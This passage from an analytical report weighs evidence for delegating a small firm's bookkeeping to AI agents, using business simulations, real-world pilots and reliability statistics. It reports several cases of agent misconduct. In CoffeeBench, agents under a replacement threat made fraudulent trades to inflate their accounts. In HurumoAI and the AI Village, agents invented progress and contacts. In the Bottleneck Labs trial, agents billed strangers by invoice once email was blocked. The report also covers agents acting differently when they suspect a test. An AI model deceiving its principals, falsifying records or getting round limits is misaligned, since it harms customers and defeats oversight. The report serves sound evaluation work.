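Chen and colleagues rank each model by its best run, which is even less useful to a firm. GPT-5.6 Sol comes second with $11.3 million, but it went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost at least 63% of its starting $1 million in every run, and its best run ended with $365,346.

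The choice of measure can decide which system looks better. In an invented example, two systems each run a small shop ten times. The shop starts each run with $10,000 and can borrow more. A run counts as insolvent if the shop loses more than the original $10,000.

| System | Profit in ten runs ($ thousand) | Mean | Worst run | Insolvent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60, 55, 50, 45, −90 | 50 | −90 | 1 of 10 |
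| B | 60, 55, 50, 45, 45, 41, 40, −11, −12, −13 | 30 | −13 | 3 of 10 |

System A has the higher mean and fewer insolvent runs, but its one failure leaves the owner $80,000 in debt, which is far worse than system B's worst run. If acceptable performance means staying solvent, A is acceptable in 90% of runs and B in 70%. If it means losing no more than $20,000, A is still acceptable in 90% and B in 100%. The owner should therefore choose the definition before seeing the results.

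Ten runs also give imprecise estimates. The 95% interval for the share of insolvent runs is about 0.3% to 45% for A and 7% to 65% for B, so A may not be safer than B. The worst run is even harder to interpret, because it tends to get worse as testers add runs. If a system has a 5% chance of a disaster in each run, the chance of at least one disaster is 40% in ten runs and 92% in 50. Testers should compare worst runs only between systems with the same number of runs.

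### False accounts under pressure

The simulator in CoffeeBench keeps a ledger for every firm, so the researchers could see how each firm made its profit. In the main trial, the model under test ran one roaster and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit, and the researchers saw no misconduct. No model under test traded with or messaged the rival roaster.

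Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. GPT-6 Astra, which ran one of the roasters, proposed on the first day that the two rivals each sell the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, but neither would be better off.

A profit target led to a similar trade. Each roaster sold the other a kilogram of raw coffee for $12,000, though it had cost about $7. Each recorded a profit of nearly $12,000 on its sale and no expense on its purchase, because coffee counts as an asset until the firm uses or sells it. To keep its $12,000 kilogram on the books, one roaster later turned down real orders from both retailers.

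The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which GPT-6 Astra and its rival made such a trade. Revaluation means the simulator reduces overpriced stock to its market value when the run ends.

| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Profit target, no revaluation | Profit target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
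| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of GPT-6 Astra alone would have missed the completed fraud, because the trade needs a partner. The result also depended on the accounting rules and the instructions. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or banned fraud stopped the inflated trades. The agents then tried to reach the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost.

The original instructions were unusually provocative. They stated that profit and costs didn't matter to the agent's evaluation and left the method entirely to the agent. The trial therefore shows what these models may do under strong pressure, but not how often they would falsify accounts in normal work. For the bookkeepers, the most similar risk is an owner who writes "we need $50,000 of profit for the bank loan" in the shared notes. A tester could add that sentence to half of the runs and compare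 the accounts.

### A sudden rise in demand

The largest of these simulations covers a town rather than a single company. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a model of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, where they work, shop and in some cases own businesses. The simulator records every payment, and the total amount of money always matches the accounts, so the researchers could follow money through the town.

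One experiment compared runs with 0.5 and 6 tourist arrivals per hour, with nine runs of two simulated weeks at each level. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with more tourists, because about 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each of them took in 3.07 times as much. But wages were only 3% higher, a difference that chance could easily explain, so they made up 20% of revenue, compared with 90% when there were fewer tourists. Owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices on their menus.

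The agents could have reacted, since owners had a tool for setting prices, but they used it only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool uses. Regmi and colleagues attribute this partly to the menus' starting prices, which are easy to leave alone. A firm that saw only the rise in revenue would conclude that the town had adapted well to the tourists.

The agents' wealth ranking also changed more in longer trials. After two weeks, the agents were in almost the same order from richest to poorest as at the start, with a rank correlation of 0.964. The correlation was 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26. The 12-week figure comes from four runs and the 26-week figure from just one, but every 12-week run had a lower correlation than every two-week run. Two-week trials alone would have made the ranking look fixed.

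Even a long trial may not test memory. When Regmi and colleagues removed the agents' memory, none of the town's outcomes changed detectably, whereas changing the model affected all of them. The memory comparison used only six pairs of runs per condition, so it could have missed a small effect. The agents may also have needed little memory to shop and work shifts. The monthly close requires a lot of memory, so a trial for the bookkeepers should include decisions that depend on something the team read months earlier.

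### What to record besides profit

A final score can reward behaviour that a firm would not want. CEO-Bench counts only cash, so GPT-5.6 Sol's best run scored $11.3 million even though the company had no customers left by day 420. An owner who wanted to continue after day 500 would have had no business to run. The tester should therefore record the company's state at the end, including its customers, debts and unfinished work, as well as three things during the run.

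To measure **broken commitments**, the tester lists everything the team has promised or is obliged to do by a set date, such as payments, tax filings and replies. If 200 of these fall due in a simulated quarter and the team misses six, the rate is 3%. Raw totals can mislead when workloads differ. In MerchantBench, human participants paid RMB 5,622 in fines on average, while Qwen3.7-Max paid RMB 1,295 in its best-earning set-up. But the humans handled 9,442 orders and the agent 1,929, so the humans paid RMB 0.60 per order and the agent RMB 0.67.

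The seriousness of each breach also matters. Business Arena fines agents for selling without the required permit, and the fine rises from at least $500 for the first sale to at least $2,500 for the fifth and each later one. Ten such sales cost at least $20,000, a quarter of the starting capital. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had none.

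**False accounts.** The simulator keeps the true ledger, so the tester can check every figure the team reports against it. The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If honest mistakes are equally likely to raise or lower reported profit, there is only a 1 in 256 chance that eight independent mistakes will all raise it. Eight errors that all overstate profit would therefore be a reason to read the agents' messages, although a single misunderstanding could also have caused them all.

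**Recovery after a shock.** In one Business Arena run, GPT-5.5 had no cash left on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in inventory. It stopped its pricing script, sold off slow-moving goods, cut its advertising and kept the business going. To measure recovery, a tester needs to know what would have happened without the shock. Pan and colleagues built a way to save the agent's context, its files and the state of the market together, so that testers can resume the run from the same day several times.

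Suppose a shop earns $100 a day from day 40 to day 90 in an undisturbed continuation. In a second continuation, its main supplier raises prices on day 40, and the shop earns $40 a day for ten days and then $90 a day for the remaining 40. The shock has cost 10 × $60 + 40 × $10 = $1,000. The agent reacted within ten days, but 40% of the cost came afterwards because earnings stayed $10 a day below the undisturbed level.

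### How well the results apply to a real firm

Most of these scores are for a single agent. The six agents in CoffeeBench run separate firms with conflicting interests, and the 100 agents in the town mostly act for themselves. The vending machine trial comes closest to testing a handoff, because one agent gives orders to another, but a single agent still makes the business decisions. None of these trials has a reviewer checking an analyst's work for a year, so they provide little evidence about whether a cooperating team corrects its errors or spreads them.

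It is also unclear how well a model's results in one simulated business predict its results in another. Nine models took part in both Business Arena and CEO-Bench. Claude Fable 5 was among the best in both and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the worst, but the results of these five are hard to reconcile:

| Model | Business Arena: runs that kept their capital | CEO-Bench: bankrupt runs | CEO-Bench: best final cash, from $1 million |
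|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | $75,126 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 | $365,346 |

GPT-5.5 looks like a safe choice in one trial but a very poor one in the other, partly because CEO-Bench is harder and much longer. Qwen 3.7 Max never kept its capital in Business Arena, yet it earned more than any other agent in MerchantBench. The software around the model also affects results. Qwen 3.7 Max earned almost three times as much in one MerchantBench setup as in the other, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in CEO-Bench when Chen and colleagues ran them in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

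Success with a simulated shop is weak evidence about bookkeeping if it doesn't carry over to a simulated software company. A firm would learn more from simulating a year of its own kind of work, with invented invoices, contracts and bank statements for which the tester knows the correct ledger. All five bookkeepers should take part, with the tools and notes they would have in the real job.

Another weakness is the small number of runs. If three runs all avoid bankruptcy, the true bankruptcy rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With ten such runs, it could be as high as 26%. To bring this limit below 5%, a firm would need 59 runs without a bankruptcy. In CoffeeBench, a 90-day run with six agents cost $124 on average, so 59 would cost about $7,300. A software supplier with many customers might be able to afford that, but one small firm would struggle to.

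Average scores have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first in CoffeeBench, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which averaged $14,369. With only three runs, the 95% interval for Sonnet's mean is about $7,100 to $24,700. Astra's results varied much less, and its interval, about $12,400 to $16,300, lies inside Sonnet's. The trial therefore can't show which of the two earns more.

More runs help less if they all take place in the same simulated world. Pan and colleagues estimate that a single run measures differences between models with a reliability of 0.626, and the average of ten runs with a reliability of 0.944, where 1 means no noise from run to run. But all their runs used one version of the market, and they say that other versions are a separate question. Chen and colleagues also used a single random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's chance events. A firm should change the suppliers,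 contracts and surprises in every run.

Finally, a model may recognise a simulation and behave differently than it would in a real company. CoffeeBench's agents know they are in a simulation, because their instructions include its rules and scoring method. When GPT-6 Astra proposed the $12,000 trade, it argued that "the score recognizes B2B sales at delivery". An agent that talks about the score may be treating the fraud as a move in a game, and might not try it with real accounts.

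A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may also behave better than usual, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every inflated trade in the simulation, which doesn't prove that it would do so in a real firm. The audit warning stopped the fraud, which shows that an agent's conduct can depend heavily on whether it expects someone to check.

A firm can test whether agents behave differently when they know the company is simulated by telling them so in only half of the runs. Suppose the bookkeeping agents hide a mismatch with a false entry in 12 of 200 simulated months when told, and in 2 of 200 when not told. Telling them then makes a difference, and the firm should give more weight to the second figure. Equal rates would be less informative, because the agents might have recognised the simulation in both halves, for example from suppliers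 that don't exist or a bank that always answers at once. Using real customers and real money, as Anthropic did in its shop experiment Project Vend, removes many of these clues.

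## Pilots with real customers, money and systems

A pilot is a limited trial with real customers, money or systems. Real customers beg for discounts and order things as a joke, which can't happen in Vending-Bench, where a formula calculates sales from prices. A pilot also exposes agents to outside companies with their own rules, such as LinkedIn, which bans automated accounts. It can take up strangers' time or cost them money.

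A real setting doesn't always convince the agents that it is real. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents use the open internet, but Gemini 3 Pro still wrote in its reasoning that it was day 274 "in this simulation", as Tekofsky (2026) reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

### A shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. For about a month, a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Part of the business was simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

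The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the agent into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the next phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper better tools and added two other agents, one that made custom merchandise and a manager called Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets and ruled on financial requests, which Anthropic hoped would stop the shopkeeper's indiscriminate discounts and giveaways.

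After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A discount costs the shop part of the price, while a refund or credit costs it all of the revenue. Anthropic doesn't give the sums involved, so this table applies the reported changes to invented amounts:

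| Concession | Before the manager | With the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 × $3 = $300 | 20 × $3 = $60 |
| Free items | 20 × $5 = $100 | 10 × $5 = $50 |
| Refunds | 10 × $15 = $150 | 30 × $15 = $450 |
| Store credits | 10 × $15 = $150 | 20 × $15 = $300 |
| Total | $700 | $860 |

Here the shop makes 80 concessions instead of 140 but gives away 23% more money. With smaller refunds it would save money, so the published figures aren't enough to tell whether the manager helped.

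The manager denied more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or 89% of the total. These figures don't give a correction rate, the share of bad requests that the manager stopped, because some of the requests were presumably reasonable. With 900 requests and 100 justified denials, the manager would have stopped a third of the bad requests if there were 300, but all of them if there were only 100. Someone would have to judge a sample of the approvals to estimate the rate.

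Anthropic says the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The manager also sometimes got figures wrong. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the correct gap is $12,350.80.

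Anthropic gives more credit to procedures and tools. The shopkeeper now had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, so its prices rose and its delivery estimates became longer but more realistic. Its inventory system showed what each item had cost, and payment links let it collect money before ordering. The merchandise agent also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of roles. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

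Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so the pilot can't show how much each change contributed. Customer behavior changed too, because employees had begun to tire of pushing for deals. By then Anthropic had shops in San Francisco, New York and London, so it could have tried the manager in some shops and not others, although three cities would still be a very small sample.

Anthropic let new customers, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, test the set-ups from both phases. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the reporters persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

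Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of shops and cafés. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson as doubting that humans could do much better than the vending agent now does. But the article describes a test with about 25 journalists in which an agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as obtained when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* covers a shop whose agent received $100,000 and a three-year lease. In its first two weeks, the agent made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely.

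### A start-up that invented its progress

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in June 2025 and staffed it with five agents, including a co-chief executive, a technology chief and a head of sales. They produced a working prototype of an app within three months. Almost a year after its founding, the company had users but no income.

*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how the startup's technology chief, an AI agent, gave Ratliff a detailed report that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, although no development work had taken place. Once an agent had invented something, it stayed in the agent's memory and was later recalled as fact.

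In an interview for Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff said that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. This was an offhand remark, and he didn't say whether he meant reports, statements or conversations. The figure also excludes fabrications he didn't notice, so if he caught only half of all fabrications, the true share would be 20%.

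Even as a rough guess, the figure matters for delegation, because an owner who knows that a tenth of the reports are false, but not which ones, has to check them all. Ratliff found that verifying the agents' output created more work for him.

The company also had problems that few simulation designers would have thought to include. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours to plan it and used up $30 of credits before he stopped them. LinkedIn quickly banned all the agents except the co-chief executive, which it banned the day after that agent gave a talk to LinkedIn staff.

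### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a trial that the firm ran and published itself. Seven agents, each on a different model, had 72 hours, $300, a computer and a bank account, and were told to make as much money as they could. Each agent ran its own business, so the trial did not test an AI organization.

None of the agents earned anything from a customer. Together they sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers for $12,431. Qwen 3.8 billed $12,350 of this. When email providers blocked its advertising, it sent 50 invoices for software audits nobody had ordered, because the payment company Stripe would deliver them by email. Grok 4.5 got around its email limit in the same way, with invoices totaling $81. It had also emailed job seekers whose addresses it found on a public forum, and one of them complained of getting about three messages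 a day. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and voided the invoices only after recipients of Qwen's emails complained.

The agents spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, and the firm paid about $2,800 more to run the models. The $300 budgets limited what the firm could lose through the agents' bank accounts, but they didn't protect strangers, whom Qwen billed for 41 times its budget.

### False claims in the AI Village

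The AI Village comes closer to an organization working over months. AI Digest, which runs it, gives each agent a computer and a persistent memory, and the agents share a group chat. Between April and December 2025, AI Digest set 16 goals for 19 models from several companies.

While four agents were organizing an event, one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents all came to treat the list as real and wasted more than eight hours on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the error spread even though the models came from different companies. It recommends labeling every shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it.

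In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky (2025) describes how a false claim grew among Claude agents. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they emailed charities to promote it. One charity, Heifer International, declined twice. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Over dozens of emails, this became a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1 repeated that claim even though its notes also recorded the rejection, so having the correct information in memory didn't prevent the error.

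The agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

AI Digest later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases (about 0.06%) in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. That percentage is a poor measure of how often the agents' claims were false. Tekofsky had found no such intention behind the Claude agents' emails, so a firm that searched its agents' reasoning only for plans to deceive would have missed them.

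Human corrections didn't always work either. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes agents that spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them so, the agents concluded that the people were deceiving them, and one agent later recorded that the agents had been right to trust their own experience. If the owner of the bookkeeping firm corrects a note, someone should check a week later whether the correction is still there.

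Tekofsky calls these events "existence proofs", meaning they show what can happen but not how often. Models from late 2025 also did much better than those from the spring.

### Anecdotes and measurements

| Pilot | What the organizers counted | Ground truth | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Net worth over about a month | The shop's accounts | One run |
| Project Vend, second phase | Concessions, approvals and profit | The shop's records | Several shops, but no comparison group without a manager |
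| HurumoAI | No systematic count of false claims | Whatever Ratliff checked himself | One company |
| Bottleneck Labs | Invoices, emails, spending and revenue | Payment, bank and email records | One run per model, after an earlier trial by the same firm |
| AI Village | Emails, money raised and stated intentions to fabricate | Replies from outsiders and the agents' logs | One copy of each model, over many goals |

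The Bottleneck Labs figures are better evidence than Ratliff's 10% because they come from records that the agents didn't write. But with only one run per model, they can't show how often Qwen 3.8 would bill strangers if the firm repeated the trial. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents in a live environment in February 2026, describes several cases in which agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Checking reports against the system in this way is good evidence that some were false, but to calculate how often that happens, the researchers would also need to count the true ones.

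Anecdotes are still useful for deciding what to test. The bookkeeping firm could have its owner joke about not paying a supplier, or have a friendly customer ask for a refund that isn't due.

### A better pilot

Before the pilot starts, the firm should write down what it will count, who will decide what is true, how long the pilot will last and which results would end it. Otherwise it can pick whichever number looks best afterwards. An owner could, for example, report the 80% drop in discounts but leave out the rise in refunds. For the bookkeepers, the main outcome could be whether the monthly close meets the firm's existing standard.

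The firm should also decide in advance to count it as a failure whenever a person has to step in to prevent harm. The onion contract did no harm only because an employee happened to know the law. If nobody will watch the team after delegation, a result that depended on someone watching is evidence against delegating.

For the first three months, the agents run in parallel with the firm's human bookkeeper, who keeps the real books while they process the same 900 transactions in a separate copy. The bookkeeper and the agents should not see each other's entries. An outside accountant then settles the differences without knowing who made which entry. Petersson recommends that large companies do something similar, with AI running a "shadow copy" alongside the real business.

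Suppose the two ledgers differ on 36 transactions. The agents alone are wrong on 20, the bookkeeper alone on 12, and both are wrong in different ways on four. That makes 24 errors for the agents and 16 for the bookkeeper. They may also have made the same mistake on some of the other 864, so the accountant checks a random 144 of those. She finds one shared error, which suggests about six among all 864. Adding those six to each count gives estimated error rates of 30/900 = 3.3% for the agents and 22/900 = 2.4% for the bookkeeper. This doesn't prove the bookkeeper is better, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 about one time in five.

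Parallel running is safe because the agents' actions have no effect, but that also means the firm can't see how they respond when a supplier argues with them until it lets them act.

**Reversible actions first.** The agents should start with actions that the firm can undo completely. Bottleneck Labs could void its agents' invoices, but it couldn't unsend 2,797 emails. The limits below are only examples:

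| Action | How the firm can undo it | Limit during the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a transaction | Restore the old entry | Daily backup of ledger and notes |
| Email a supplier | Send a correction | Ten messages a day, to known contacts |
| Pay a supplier | Ask for the money back | $200 per payment, from an account holding $1,000 |
| File a tax return | Amend it, perhaps with a penalty | A person files it |

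Even a ledger entry becomes hard to undo once a bank has relied on it to grant a loan. Before going live, the firm should also practise undoing entries by posting 20 false ones, reversing them and checking that no trace remains in the agents' notes.

**Caps on loss.** The bank and the mail system should enforce the limits on spending and messages, because an agent can ignore or misread an instruction. A limit on each payment should be combined with a low account balance and no overdraft. At $200 per payment and ten payments a day, the agents could spend $10,000 in a working week before a weekly review, but not if the account holds only $1,000. The limit on messages should cover every route to outsiders, including invoices, since two of the Bottleneck Labs agents switched to invoices when they could no longer send emails. Each message should also give the address of a person who can stop the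 agents, so that a complaint doesn't go to the agent that caused it.

The firm should also record who actually communicates with whom, because it can't infer this from the system's design. In a July 2026 incident at the AI company Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to be isolated turned out to be communicating with each other. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described this as an especially worrying aspect of the incident.

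Even a well-run pilot of this length includes only three monthly closes, which, like three simulated runs, are too few to rule out a high failure rate. The 900 transactions give a much more precise estimate of everyday errors, but a firm can't learn from them how the team would handle a year-end it has never reached.

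## How much evidence justifies delegation

Audits, simulations and pilots give the firm failure rates. Whether those rates are low enough depends on how much harm a failure would cause and on who would otherwise do the work.

### The condition for delegating

A firm should delegate a job if

B − pL − C

is higher for the agents than for the best alternative. B is the value of the finished work minus the cost of doing it, p is the probability of failure, L is the loss if the work fails, and C is the cost of checking. The alternatives include a script and a human bookkeeper, who has a failure rate too.

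Suppose the firm is considering two jobs, classifying purchases and paying suppliers, each worth $1,000 a month. For either job, the agents cost $50 to run and $50 to check, and they fail in 3% of months. A bookkeeper costs $400 and fails in 1% of months. The firm can reverse a wrong classification for $300, but a payment to the wrong account loses $20,000 for good.

| Job | Agents | Bookkeeper |
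|---|---|---|
| Classify purchases (L = $300) | 1,000 − 50 − 9 − 50 = $891 | 1,000 − 400 − 3 = $597 |
| Pay suppliers (L = $20,000) | 1,000 − 50 − 600 − 50 = $300 | 1,000 − 400 − 200 = $400 |

The firm should delegate the classification but not the payments, although the agents are equally likely to fail at both. Before losses from failures, the agents save $300 a month, but they fail in two more months out of 100 than the bookkeeper does. They are therefore the better choice only if a failure costs less than 300/0.02 = $15,000. An owner who wrongly assumed that the bookkeeper never failed would set this limit at $10,000 and delegate too little. The firm should measure the bookkeeper's failure rate with the same audit it uses for the agents.

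The best alternative may also combine AI work with human review. If a person approves every payment for an extra $150 a month and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones, the expected loss falls to $60 and the total is $690, less than either option in the table. But this isn't delegation, because someone checks every result.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also make reversibility central. They count drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible. They point out that heavy monitoring can make a person the cheaper choice for high-stakes work, and that for short, unimportant tasks the overhead of delegating can exceed their value.

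The condition uses average losses, which suits a firm that can survive many failures. A firm with $15,000 in the bank may not survive its first $20,000 mistake, so it also needs a limit on any single loss.

### How many weeks without a failure

Suppose the owner wants to be 95% confident that grave failures, such as a large payment to the wrong account, occur in at most one week in 1,000. This demand is reasonable, since it still allows a 5% chance of a grave failure each year.

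By the rule of three used for audits, this takes about 3,000 weeks without a failure, if the weeks are independent. Solving 0.999^n = 0.05 gives the exact number:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,995 weeks

That is about 57 years. If the trial includes one failure, it has to be longer still:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Weeks needed with no failure | Weeks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 week in 10 | 29 | 46 |
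| At most 1 week in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| At most 1 week in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A supplier could run 100 copies of the team for 30 weeks each and collect 3,000 weeks of data, but the trial would miss errors that take more than 30 weeks to build up. Simulating years of work avoids this problem. At the price of a CoffeeBench run, 3,000 simulated weeks would cost about $29,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when simulation makes it easy to run a long enough test, the main question becomes whether the test software and the method for judging results are trustworthy. If there is a 10% chance that the simulator can't produce the kind of contract that causes grave failures, running more simulated weeks would never remove that doubt.

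### Even odds after a clean record

The owner may prefer to know how likely a clean record is to continue. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate λ. An observer with no prior knowledge treats every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ weeks without a failure, high rates have become implausible, and the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). For any given λ, the chance of another t weeks without a failure is e^(−λt). Averaging over λ gives

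P(t more weeks without a failure) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is 1/2, so a clean record of any length gives only even odds that an equally long one will follow. After 50 clean weeks, the team has a 50/51 = 98% chance of another clean week, but only a 50/102 = 49% chance of a clean year. For a 95% chance of a clean year, the firm would need a clean record of 19 × 52 = 988 weeks.

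With prior knowledge, the formula becomes

P = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b describe the prior belief. When a is 1, b works like b earlier weeks without a failure. Suppose the owner starts with a belief worth 500 such weeks. The chance of a clean year is then 500/552 = 90.6% before any testing and 550/602 = 91.4% after 50 clean weeks. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior belief, so the owner needs good reasons for it.

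Experience at other firms could be one reason to delegate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n trials, someone with no prior knowledge should give the next trial a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. If the team has worked well at eight similar firms, its probability of working well at the next is 90%. They warn that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and the same problem applies to comparing firms' books.

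The even odds depend on the values of a and b we choose to express ignorance. Another common choice, a = ½ and b = 0, gives 71%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such details are open to dispute, but they were concerned with systems whose required reliability exceeded the feasible evidence by several orders of magnitude, and no reasonable choice of a and b makes up that difference. For the bookkeepers, the assumption of a constant failure rate is more doubtful than the choice of a and b. If errors accumulate in the shared notes, the odds are worse than even.

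One failure also lowers the forecast sharply, because it adds 1 to the exponent a. With no prior knowledge, one failure in 50 weeks cuts the chance of a year without failures from 49% to 24%. Fixing the cause doesn't entitle the firm to ignore the old failure, because the fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired system for a long time.

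Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 units at the 130th. The improvement was less than fourfold, but it took almost 12 times as much total testing.

### Why a second checker doesn't replace testing

A firm might be able to show high reliability by multiplying two moderate failure rates, but only if the analyst's errors are no harder than others for the reviewer to catch. For example, if the analyst makes a grave error in one week in 100 and the reviewer misses one in 100 grave errors, a grave error should get through only once in 10,000 weeks.

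Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* showed why tests can't confirm independence at such low rates. Suppose three versions of a program vote on every result, and each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Now suppose two of them actually fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably include no joint failure, so the testers might accept independence and report a failure rate over 300 times too low. To rule this out, they would have to test the whole system for as long as they would test one with no backup.

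An experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, gives good reason to expect joint failures. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written by different people, on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two agents that run on the same model are probably less independent than those programmers were.

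Butler and Finelli wrote about aircraft, where the required failure probability can be one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Demonstrating this would take about 1.1 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Bookkeeping doesn't need reliability this high, and it may also fall under an exception they identify, which is that testing takes much less time when a system rarely receives inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, demonstrating even the aircraft standard would take only 16 days.

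The monthly close happens only once a month, but agents can work through a simulated month in hours. However, the calculation treats every input as a separate trial, and the months aren't separate because January's mistakes carry over into February's books. Testers also need time to check each result, and checking a set of books may take longer than producing it.

### From the test record to the firm's own work

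Even a long test record may not carry over to real work, because the real work may differ from the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much less reliable at one site than at another. Suppose the bookkeepers fail on 0.5% of routine invoices and 10% of unusual ones. If unusual invoices make up 10% of the test but 30% of the firm's real invoices, the overall failure rate is 1.45% in the test and 3.35% in real work. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar problem in marketplaces, where an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks.

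The firm can draw its tests at random from last year's documents and report the failure rate for each kind of work, so that it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. This method suits work that resembles last year's, but it doesn't help with a kind of contract the firm has never had.

A second problem is that the team keeps changing. If the supplier moved to a new model every seven weeks, no version would have a record longer than seven weeks. After seven weeks without a failure, a firm could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 35% a week. Pan and colleagues say that evidence remains valid only while the tested conditions are materially unchanged, and that a firm should record every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects.

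Retesting with a new model can be fairly cheap if the firm keeps a set of past cases with known answers. But such a set is too small to show that serious failures are rare, so the firm has to judge how much of the old model's record still counts. Suppose it counts 100 clean weeks with the old model as 20 with the new one. After seven more clean weeks, the chance of a clean year is 27/79 = 34%, compared with 7/59 = 12% if the firm discards the old record. No published data show whether 20 is the right number. The firm could avoid the problem by keeping the old model, but it would give up any improvements, and the supplier may eventually withdraw that model.

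Developers may also tune a team to its tests. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the instructions on the same 50 cases, and every version has a true success rate of 90%. If the results are independent, there is about a 50% chance that the best version will score 98% or more by luck. The firm should therefore judge the chosen version on cases the developer has not seen, and keep auditing new samples of real work. These audits also make it harder for agents to behave well only when they recognise a test, because they can't tell which ordinary entries the auditor will draw.

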